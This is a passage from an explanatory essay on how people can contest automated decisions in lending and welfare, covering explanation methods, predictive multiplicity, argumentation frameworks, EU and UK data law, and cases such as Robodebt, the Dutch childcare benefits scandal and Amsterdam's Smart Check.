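3. The *actual* decision is what the bank's model and records produce. The model's estimate may differ from *p*, and the stored features may differ from *x*.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.8, and 85 of every 100 people with an applicant's features repay. Lending to all 100 is epistemically correct, although it is normatively incorrect for the 15 who will default. The bank may refuse the applicant if its model puts her chance at 0.75, or if the records still list a debt she has paid off. She can then contest the refusal as epistemically incorrect, even though nobody knows yet whether she would repay.

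"Normatively" refers here to the bank's own aims, whether or not they are good ones. The applicant only has to show that the bank has failed by its own standards, not change its values. Similarly, the benefits agency wants to stop payments to cheats, so it fails by its own standards if it stops paying the cleaner, who hasn't cheated. This approach suits the many disputes that the two sides settle without going to court.

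### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with £200 less debt, you would have got the loan". LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the estimate for similar applicants. Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to keep the decision the same. For example, it might find that the model almost always refuses similar applicants who have an overdraft and want a long loan, whatever else changes.

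People judge these explanations by rules of thumb. Similar applicants should get the same decision, a higher income shouldn't count against an applicant, and large savings should be enough to justify a loan. These rules have exceptions. For example, a bank may lend to an 18-year-old but refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. Even when a rule is sound, an explanation that conflicts with it is weaker evidence than it seems.

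Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 800 of 1,000 German credit records, kept the rest for testing, and looked at applicants the model refused. The model would have accepted one of them if the applicant had asked for slightly *more* money, 1,382 instead of 1,344. According to LIME, asking for more also raised the model's estimate for people like this applicant. The refusal could still be right, although most people would take these results as proof that it was a mistake. The invented probabilities below, with a threshold of 0.5, show how.

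| Amount requested | True chance of repaying | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,344 | 0.40 | Refuse | 0.45 | Refuse |
| 1,382 | 0.39 | Refuse | 0.55 | Lend |

The explanation is accurate and exposes a real fault, but the fault is that the bank was willing to make the larger loan. Once the bank corrects the model, it will refuse both amounts.

The same reasoning applies to any counterfactual. Suppose two very similar applicants should get the same decision, but the model refuses one and accepts the other. One of the two decisions is wrong, and the explanation doesn't show which.

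LIME can establish even less. A model might estimate the chance of repayment at 0.30 for one income and 0.28 for a slightly higher one, when the true chances are 0.26 and 0.27. LIME would show that income counts against the applicant, which is absurd, but the model refuses people at both incomes and both refusals are correct. Anchors has a similar limit to counterfactuals. If the model refuses all similar applicants with an overdraft, and under a sound rule people with large savings should get a loan, then the model is wrong about people who have both. But the applicant may have an overdraft and no savings, in which case the refusal could still be correct.

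The model in the German example was right in about 68% of the test cases, fewer than the roughly 70% a bank would have got right by lending to everyone. An absurd explanation can therefore be a good reason to investigate whether anyone should use the model. But that is a question of justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, and an applicant could show that the model should not be used and still not qualify for the loan.

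### Objections to the reason for a decision

Explanations are more useful when a person objects to the reason for a decision rather than its accuracy. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over employers' use of personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test score. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the score and didn't affect his work. By contrast, the explanation "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" might be enough without further evidence. A decision that depends on race is objectionable even if the prediction is accurate, so this example is compatible with the argument of Freiesleben and colleagues, who set ethical objections aside.

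It is hard to get the right counterfactual. Many are true of the same decision, and an employer that wants to avoid a dispute can truthfully tell Behm that he would have got the job with a doctorate. Checking thoroughly for discrimination is also laborious, because it includes checking combinations of characteristics. A model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. Three characteristics that could each be changed or left alone give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

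Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find other failures. In one of Huang and Grote's invented cases, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The explanation "you would be at lower risk if you weren't vegan" reveals the mistake only to someone who knows all this. In another, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the error if the explanation happened to mention that ratio, but it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record.

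### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: predictive multiplicity, wrong data and neglected overruling evidence. Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person. It arises because developers make many choices when they train a model, and different choices, just as defensible, would have produced a different model. Developers base some choices on what they know about lending, make others by convention, and leave some to chance, such as the random numbers that start the training. Researchers call a group of equally good models a Rashomon set.

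Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. Let *g* be the probability that a randomly drawn model accepts her. The proof that such a model has a substantial chance of being wrong about her takes two lines:

- If the correct decision is to refuse, a randomly drawn model is wrong with probability *g*.
- If the correct decision is to lend, a randomly drawn model is wrong with probability 1 − *g*.

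The probability of error is therefore at least the smaller of *g* and 1 − *g*, which here is 0.30. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the correct decision. But the proof assumes that the data about the applicant contain no errors, and that the bank's model is a random draw from the same process, with no good reason to prefer it to the others. A sample of 100 models also gives only an estimate of *g*, which on average makes the bound slightly too low.

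The bound applies to a randomly drawn model, not to the refusal the applicant has already received. The fact that 30 models accept her doesn't settle whether that refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity among the evidence that can suffice for reversal, but on its own it seems to meet only the lower of Huang and Grote's standards, as a reason to review the decision. Agreement between models also proves little. If all 100 models use the same duplicate wage records, they may all flag the cleaner, and the bound is then zero.

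The result also depends on which models count as equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues require these models to come from the same selection process, so that they all reflect what the developers know about the subject. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead includes any model whose error is within a set tolerance of a reference model's. If the reference model is wrong 20% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, a model with a 21% error rate counts, but not one with 22%. A larger tolerance includes more models, which makes finding one that disagrees more likely.

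*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every equally good model is generally impractical, so researchers often take a sample or search for models with particular properties. In a dispute, searching would invite abuse, because an applicant could look for a model that accepts her and the bank could look for several that don't. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want a random sample, drawn without regard to the applicant's data. The recidivism paper also measures arbitrariness by self-consistency, the probability that two randomly drawn models agree about a person. With the models split 70/30 on the applicant, this is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, not much more than the 0.5 that coin tosses would give.

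Models can disagree for two reasons. If their estimates all lie between 0.78 and 0.82, the applicant is a borderline case at a threshold of 0.8. If the estimates range from 0.3 to 0.95, the models have learned little about people like her, and an official reading her file probably has more to add.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) accepts that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal when an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, and it looks for ways to resolve such conflicts. It is less clear how much the choice of model matters when an official makes the final decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), research has generally not tested whether differences between models affect the decisions people make with them.

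### Wrong data

Wrong data are stronger grounds for reversal. Suppose an applicant proves that her record is wrong, and the bank's model accepts her with the corrected record. The bank then has to reverse the decision or admit that it doesn't trust the model.

The cleaner is in this position. Once the duplicate entry is removed, her recorded income no longer doubles and her score presumably falls below the threshold. She needs a copy of the record and someone who will run the model again, but she doesn't need to understand the model. A correction doesn't always change the result. If another claimant's score falls from 0.95 to 0.83 and the threshold is 0.8, he has proved that the agency made an error but is still flagged.

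### Neglected overruling evidence

Sometimes the record is accurate but leaves out a fact that would change the decision. If software accuses a student of cheating on an essay, she might have drafts and a version history that show how she wrote it. The accusation may have been reasonable given the evidence the software had, but not once someone considers the drafts. Yaojun's thalassaemia is another such fact. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available. They also offer a proof that a model making the best possible use of extra evidence makes no more mistakes, on average, than the best model without it.

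That proof counts all mistakes equally, so as stated it holds only at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, a bank treats a default as four times as bad as turning away someone who would have repaid. Suppose 200 applicants look alike and 81% would repay. The bank lends to all of them and makes 38 mistakes. New evidence divides them into 100 people with a 79% chance of repaying and 100 with an 83% chance. The bank refuses the first group, including 79 people who would have repaid, and lends to the second, where 17 default. It now makes 96 mistakes instead of 38. By its own weighting it is still slightly better off, because 79 + (4 × 17) = 147 is less than 4 × 38 = 152. Extra evidence helps the bank meet its aims, but it can leave many applicants worse off.

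A bank rarely has a model that can take account of any new fact an applicant raises. The applicant has to argue that the fact changes her chances of repaying enough, and an official has to judge whether she is right, so a hearing is needed after all. Some mistakes are also impossible to prove at the time. If all the evidence suggests that an applicant will default, but he would have won the lottery and repaid the loan, the refusal is normatively incorrect even though nobody could have shown it.

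### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote suggest that people should choose their own counterfactuals by querying the model a limited number of times. Behm could have asked whether he would have got an interview with a better personality test score, and then whether he would have got one if he were of another race. This would make it harder for an employer to avoid scrutiny by giving a true but useless explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar "what-if" access, which would let the cleaner find out what her score would be if the duplicate wages were removed.

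The number of queries has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information about other people. A person with only five queries could start with her most plausible suspicion or spread them across different kinds of error, but either way she may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about his own life than anyone else but not which part of it is causing the pain. A good doctor knows what to ask him. They therefore propose that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge help people choose their queries and use the answers. At a threshold of 0.8, the benefits agency flags 1,780 people, and giving each of them an hour of help would take one full-time case worker about a year.

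### Checking whether a decision followed the rules

An explanation of how a system reached a decision may not show whether the system followed the rules. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that organisations write the relevant rules as a formal specification that a computer can check. Organisations would also keep their records and old versions of their software so that they could later test a contested decision against the rules.

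Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of Lufthansa's pricing software, which raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition regulator cleared Lufthansa of wrongdoing, but made clear that it didn't matter that an algorithm had set the prices. The researchers turn the regulator's concerns into two rules that a computer could check. The airline must sell all the cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones, and prices in each band must stay within 30% of their average on the same route over the previous five years.

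The benefits agency could similarly specify that its software must never count the same wages twice, but it would struggle to define a "good reason" for reporting a rise in income late. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the regulations are clear and depend little on facts outside the system.

### Arguing with the system's reasons

In computational argumentation, a decision rests on a network of reasons that support or attack one another. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that this would let people dispute how a system reached a result as well as the result itself. In their example, a bank lends only to people in continuous employment, so it rejects anyone who has taken a career break. A parent given a simple explanation might learn only that the break counted against them. If the bank shows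 its reasoning, the parent can object to treating parental leave as a gap in employment, and the bank can add an exception.

The cleaner's case could be a small network of this kind. The claim under dispute is "stop the payment". It starts with a strength of 0.5, and the agency stops the payment if the final strength is above 0.5. Three reasons bear on it:

- "Her income has doubled" supports the claim, with a strength of 0.8.
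- "She reported every earlier change on time" attacks the claim, with a strength of 0.4.
- "The two entries record the same wages" attacks the first reason. Its strength is only 0.1, because nobody has seen her payslips.

A common method called DF-QuAD starts with the outermost reasons. The doubt about the wage entries reduces the strength of "her income has doubled" by a tenth, from 0.8 to 0.72. Support for stopping the payment now exceeds the attack on it by 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32. The claim's strength therefore rises 32% of the way from 0.5 towards 1, to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.32) = 0.66, and the agency stops the payment.

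Then the cleaner produces her payslips, and the official raises the strength of "the two entries record the same wages" to 0.9. The strength of "her income has doubled" falls to 0.08, so the attack on the claim is now stronger than its support by 0.32. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.32) = 0.34, and the payments continue.

She could also accept that her income appears to have doubled but argue that this should matter less. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each connection between reasons its own weight. If the agency halved the weight of the connection between "her income has doubled" and the claim, the support would fall from 0.72 to 0.36, even without the payslips. That is less than the opposing 0.4, so the claim would fall to 0.48. Unlike the payslips, which correct a fact about one person, the new weight would change the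 agency's policy on sudden rises in income.

Software can also work backwards from the result someone wants. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) look for changes in the initial strength of reasons that would turn a refused credit application into an approved one. Their search often succeeds, but in some networks no such change exists. Yin and colleagues' method for connections found suitable weights for every network in an experiment, but the networks were randomly generated and the target was always reachable. Finding weights that produce the result the cleaner wants doesn't show that she deserves it, so she still needs a reason for changing them, such as the payslips.

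Correcting one person's case could also help others. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) used a language model to turn clinical guidelines for an aggressive brain tumour into shared networks of reasons about nine treatments. They tested the system on 360 invented patients. After looking at one patient's results, they adjusted the strengths of some reasons about one dose of radiotherapy and clarified two definitions. Across all patients, the share of recommendations that matched the expected answers rose from 80% to 88%, about the same as when they asked the language model directly.

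A benefits agency could use something similar so that the cleaner's complaint protects everyone whose wages appear twice. But an incorrect change would affect just as many people. In this test, the researchers made the corrections themselves, and they deliberately started with a version of the system that performed only moderately well. An oncologist had helped write and check the rules that supplied the expected answers. Dejl and colleagues haven't yet studied how useful the system is to other people. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, want to use argumentation in systems that present evidence for and against several options, and describe this as a long-term research agenda.

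### Goals, costs and unequal skills

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave challenges to the decision-maker's goal or threshold out of their framework. If a claimant's features mean a 70% chance of fraud, flagging her at a threshold of 0.6 is epistemically correct, and she can't use the framework to argue that 0.6 is too low. The framework also doesn't help the claimants' association, which objects to the scoring itself. Past data may also reflect discrimination. If investigators looked hardest at certain neighbourhoods, 100 equally good models trained on their rulings could all learn to focus on those neighbourhoods. An argumentation system could include objections to the agency's policy, but somebody would still have to decide who could change that policy.

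Contesting a decision also takes time and skill, even with a case worker's help. Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people can more easily game a model once they understand it, so giving everyone more information could increase inequality.

For organisations, the main objections are that what-if access could reveal trade secrets and that helping people contest decisions would add costs. A bank that wanted to report predictive multiplicity would have to train many models and make sure that each met its fairness standards. It would also have to read whatever evidence applicants sent. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't give people enough information to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them at all. They also argue that European data protection law may already give people rights to this information.

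The framework proposed by Freiesleben and colleagues works best when the decision-maker and the person affected both want the correct decision. A bank gains from finding applicants who will repay, but an agency with a savings target may not gain from finding honest claimants. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. An agency that chooses which models to compare, or how much of the record to disclose, can weaken a claimant's case before she makes it.

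Disclosing the record is probably the cheapest of these measures. If the agency had to send the cleaner the wage entries with its decision, she could see the duplicate without querying the model or comparing it with 99 others, and would know to bring her payslips.

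## Whether legal rights and appeals correct decisions and the rules behind them

In the EU, the cleaner can request the wage entries herself instead of waiting for the agency to send them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her ask any organisation for the personal data it holds about her and have mistakes corrected, whether software or an official made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR deals specifically with automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for organisations that make or use certain systems. These rights mostly help one person with one decision and do much less to correct a faulty rule, as Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed.

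### The right to a human, a hearing and a challenge

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list them. The benefits agency would probably rely on such a law.

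The GDPR doesn't explain what contesting a decision involves. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that official guidance suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but doesn't specify how to carry it out. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest must be more than the right to human intervention.

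The word "solely" is another weakness in Article 22. Green warned that an agency could try to escape the article by having a clerk approve every stop. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has made this harder.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

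The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could have been left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

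The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The court filled the gap in the exception for decisions authorised by law, requiring any such law to give people at least the same rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision.

Suppose a contractor calculates a benefits agency's fraud scores, and officials who have 96 seconds per file stop 98 of every 100 flagged payments. The score probably plays a determining role, even though an official signs each stop. If officials cleared half the flags after speaking to the claimants, the score probably wouldn't play that role. The Court set no percentage for cases in between, and the agency holds the figures a claimant would need to prove whether the score played a determining role in her case.

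### What the organisation has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her creditworthiness as too low. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and refused to say more because its method was a trade secret.

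The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to the full judgment, published by the legal archive BAILII, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can tell which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

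That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues argue usually can't show that a decision was wrong. The Court treated access to the data as a separate right, which is more useful to the cleaner because the data would reveal the duplicate.

Companies also can't refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

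CK's experience also shows how little a legal victory can achieve. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, and its decision became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused, saying the company had already explained enough, although the company had added nothing since the judgment. CK had to sue again. The CJEU answered the questions from that second case in February 2025, more than five years after she won the first.

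### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the design and use of systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, so the agency's fraud model would probably count as high-risk.

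Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find that Article 14 only partly supports the purposes expected of oversight, such as preventing discrimination, making someone accountable and allowing for empathy. They criticise how the Act divides oversight duties between the makers and users of a system, and its lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. An agency could buy software with an excellent override function but give each official only 96 seconds to use it. They also point out that explanations can increase reliance on the machine.

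Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when an official actually made the decision. If the official weighed the score of 0.83 against other evidence before stopping the cleaner's payment, the cleaner could still ask what part the score had played. But Article 86 gives her no right to have the decision changed, so she would have to use the explanation in an ordinary appeal.

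The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. EU governments gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the new dates took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. People are unlikely to get much from Article 86 before then, because it depends on the same high-risk category.

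### Changes to Article 22 in Brussels and London

Article 22 may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which organisations may automate decisions. The new text would also clarify that an organisation can use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Member governments agreed a position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027 and notes that any part of the text could still change in the negotiations that follow. Until those negotiations finish, Article 22 applies in its original form.

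Britain, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already replaced Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate significant decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act also counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which should stop an agency from avoiding the rules by having a clerk approve decisions without considering them.

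Once a decision has been made, the cleaner would have much the same rights in Britain as in the EU. The main difference is that a British agency no longer needs one of three special reasons before it automates a decision. British law therefore relies more on people complaining afterwards, and Green objected that relying on complaints puts the burden on those the decision has already harmed.

### Due process and the Houston teachers

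The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Someone who objects to a decision by a public body can invoke the Constitution, which forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This usually means notice of the decision and a fair chance to answer it. The right depends on what the person stands to lose, so it applies whether software or an official makes the decision. It generally doesn't bind private companies such as banks.

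States have often fallen short of this standard when using algorithms. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of states that didn't tell people about a decision, explained it poorly or gave too little information about how to appeal. Those people could sue, but many lacked the money or time, or didn't know their rights.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, sued their school district over its use of EVAAS (Education Value-Added Assessment System), software that estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress in tests. The district ended some teachers' contracts because of their scores. *Designing for Contestation* recounts that the private company behind EVAAS treated its source code and method as trade secrets. As a result, neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

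The way EVAAS calculated scores, as well as its secrecy, made errors hard to correct. It compared teachers with one another, so each score depended on data about many other teachers' pupils. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Even a teacher who could prove that the software had credited her with the wrong pupils might therefore be unable to get her score corrected.

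Formally, teachers could have a hearing before they lost their jobs. In May 2017 a federal court found that this might not be enough, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right, and it let their due process claim go to trial. It rejected their other main argument, that EVAAS was too poor a measure for the district to use at all, because the Constitution allows a public employer to use even a crude measure if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The district settled that October and agreed not to end contracts on the basis of scores that teachers couldn't verify.

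The teachers therefore changed the rule by challenging the procedure. If the company had published its method and let teachers check their scores, the district might have been free to keep dismissing people based on them. Unlike the cleaner, the teachers also had a union to share the cost of the case.

### Robodebt and the debts that tribunals cancelled

In Australia, according to *Designing for Contestation*, a person who disputes an official decision usually starts by asking the agency to review it, and can then go to a tribunal, which considers the facts afresh and can replace the decision. A court can rule only on whether the decision was lawful, and normally sends the case back if it wasn't. An ombudsman can investigate faults that no single case reveals. Robodebt ran for more than three years even though welfare recipients could use all of these routes throughout.

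Robodebt's central error was income averaging. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, which Robodebt divided evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights he correctly reports no earnings and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. The software divides his annual income of A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the averaged income would reduce it by (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450. The software therefore calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

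Before Robodebt, staff who found such a discrepancy would often get pay records from the employer. Under the scheme, the department wrote to recipients instead, sometimes years after the period in question. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the department used the average. Legally, the government had to prove the debt, but in practice recipients had to disprove it. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law.

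People who appealed could win. In a series of decisions in 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney found that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The department dealt with the debts in those cases but went on averaging other people's income. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were unpublished and didn't bind the department in other cases. The department didn't appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, where the ruling would have been public. Carney's appointment was not renewed later that year.

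Legal aid lawyers then took the issue to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the need for a judgment. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt of a second client, Deanna Amato, had no lawful basis. In May 2020 it announced it would refund A$721 million. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had criticised how the department ran the scheme in a 2017 report, but hadn't settled whether averaging was legal.

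Robodebt shows that a right of appeal can work in every individual case without changing the rule. The right may even help preserve a bad rule, because an agency that quietly cancels the debts of people who complain can keep collecting from everyone else.

### Dutch parents and the courts that agreed with the rule

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. In the 2010s it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International they weren't told why the model had picked them. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents had used.

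A legal rule that had nothing to do with the model ruined many of these families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If a mother received €10,000 in benefit and owed a contribution of €1,000, but could prove she had paid only €800, the tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. Thousands of families received such demands, often for several years at once, because of missing receipts or small mistakes.

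Many parents objected and went to court. The tax authority could take years to answer and sometimes withheld documents from the parents' files. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. Each case a parent lost there set a precedent against other parents, so these appeals strengthened the rule.

Outside pressure finally changed the policy. A lawyer for one group of parents kept demanding their files, the National Ombudsman published a critical report in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, parliament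 for writing a harsh law, and the courts for upholding it. Days later, the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and in January 2021 it resigned.

In Robodebt, the Australian department was breaking the law, so a claimant could defeat the rule once a case reached the right court. Dutch judges thought the tax authority was following the law, so better explanations or easier appeals would not have changed the outcome for most parents.

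### Smart Check, a system that a city stopped itself

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures. Its Smart Check model was meant to score applications for social assistance and refer the doubtful ones to an investigator, who would decide what to do. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* described the project. The city chose a model whose workings people could inspect, used only 15 characteristics and left out demographic details such as nationality and gender. It also hired outside reviewers and consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates.

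Leaving out nationality didn't prevent bias. In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Developers reweighted the training cases, and the difference largely disappeared. The city then ran the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than expected and was no better than the existing process at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that year.

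Amsterdam compared the model with its existing process on real cases while the model was still easy to abandon. The city stopped the project before it became the normal way of checking applications, without anyone needing to sue. Robodebt's ministers, by contrast, had promised savings of more than A$1 billion before most of the letters went out, so admitting the fault would have created a budget shortfall.

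The benefit recipients' council had opposed Smart Check throughout, largely because its members objected to treating applicants as suspects. The council could only advise, and the city went ahead with the trial anyway. The city stopped because of the results, so it might have adopted a more accurate model despite the same objections. Caseworkers went back to selecting applicants, and they may have biases that nobody has measured as carefully.

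### Why individual challenges miss faults in policy

Specialists in AI regulation recognise this limit of individual rights. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them for *Two Means to an End Goal*, asking them to sort 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, and to discuss a French welfare fraud algorithm from the viewpoints of the agency and a flagged claimant. The experts distinguished individual from collective challenges, and courts from other routes such as mediation and ombudsmen.

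Some of the experts doubted that individual rights could help if a system's purpose was to punish people or if it mainly selected vulnerable groups for checks. One observed that people fight for their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". That is reasonable, because once the cleaner has her rent money, she has little reason to spend two years proving that the agency mustn't count duplicate wages. Several experts preferred collective challenges for this reason but felt that EU law had done too little to develop them.

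Many people never challenge decisions made about them. *Designing for Contestation* reports a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom said they hadn't appealed against the removal of their posts. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply. Losing a post is much less serious than losing a benefit, so the share may be different for benefit claimants. But an agency that waits for complaints will learn only about faults that affect people who complain.

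Criminal defendants have stronger rights than most decision subjects, including a right to a lawyer. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports how 17 people in American public defence tried to challenge software such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. Judges and jurors tended to accept the results uncritically. Defenders needed experts to tell them which documents to request and to explain possible flaws in court, but had trouble finding any who were available and willing to help, and often couldn't afford to hire their own. Heavy caseloads make these challenges harder. Nearly three-quarters of county public defender offices in one national survey exceeded the recommended maximum caseload, and some defenders in New Orleans once had about seven minutes per client.

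Several interviewees had also persuaded a judge to let them examine the software thoroughly, but the prosecution or the company then withdrew the evidence. The withdrawal helps the defendant, but the court never rules on whether the software is reliable, and prosecutors can use the software against the next defendant. The Australian department did much the same when it reduced Masterton's debt to zero.

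### What collective challenges need

Withdrawals of this kind are one reason a challenge to a rule usually needs an organisation's support. An organisation can bring another case when the first ends this way, whereas a defendant can't be expected to insist on a trial. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022), by Perry Keller and Archie Drake, describes how public interest groups use courts and regulators to change rules and standards as well as single decisions. These groups need money, often from crowdfunding, and enough technical and legal expertise to win. They also must find a person whose case illustrates the general problem and is strong enough to succeed.

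A court may not hear a group that sues on the public's behalf. Keller and Drake argue that GDPR rights serve the individual whose data are involved, and that the regulation was never meant as a general tool for public scrutiny. Requirements to prove harm to each person can block a group action, particularly if a system harms many people slightly. Governments also have mixed feelings about organisations that sue them. Critics can fairly ask who chose these groups to speak for the public, and some of the groups work with law firms that expect to profit.

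The claimants' association would have a better chance if it knew, before looking for a case, how many people had appealed, how many had won and what they had in common, but only the agency has those figures. Schmude and colleagues recommend opening design decisions to public deliberation early, when changing them is easier. They also want more ways to challenge a system outside the courts. One of their experts warned that agencies that did this properly would be "submerged by requests", although from many similar complaints the agency would at least learn that its rule was wrong.

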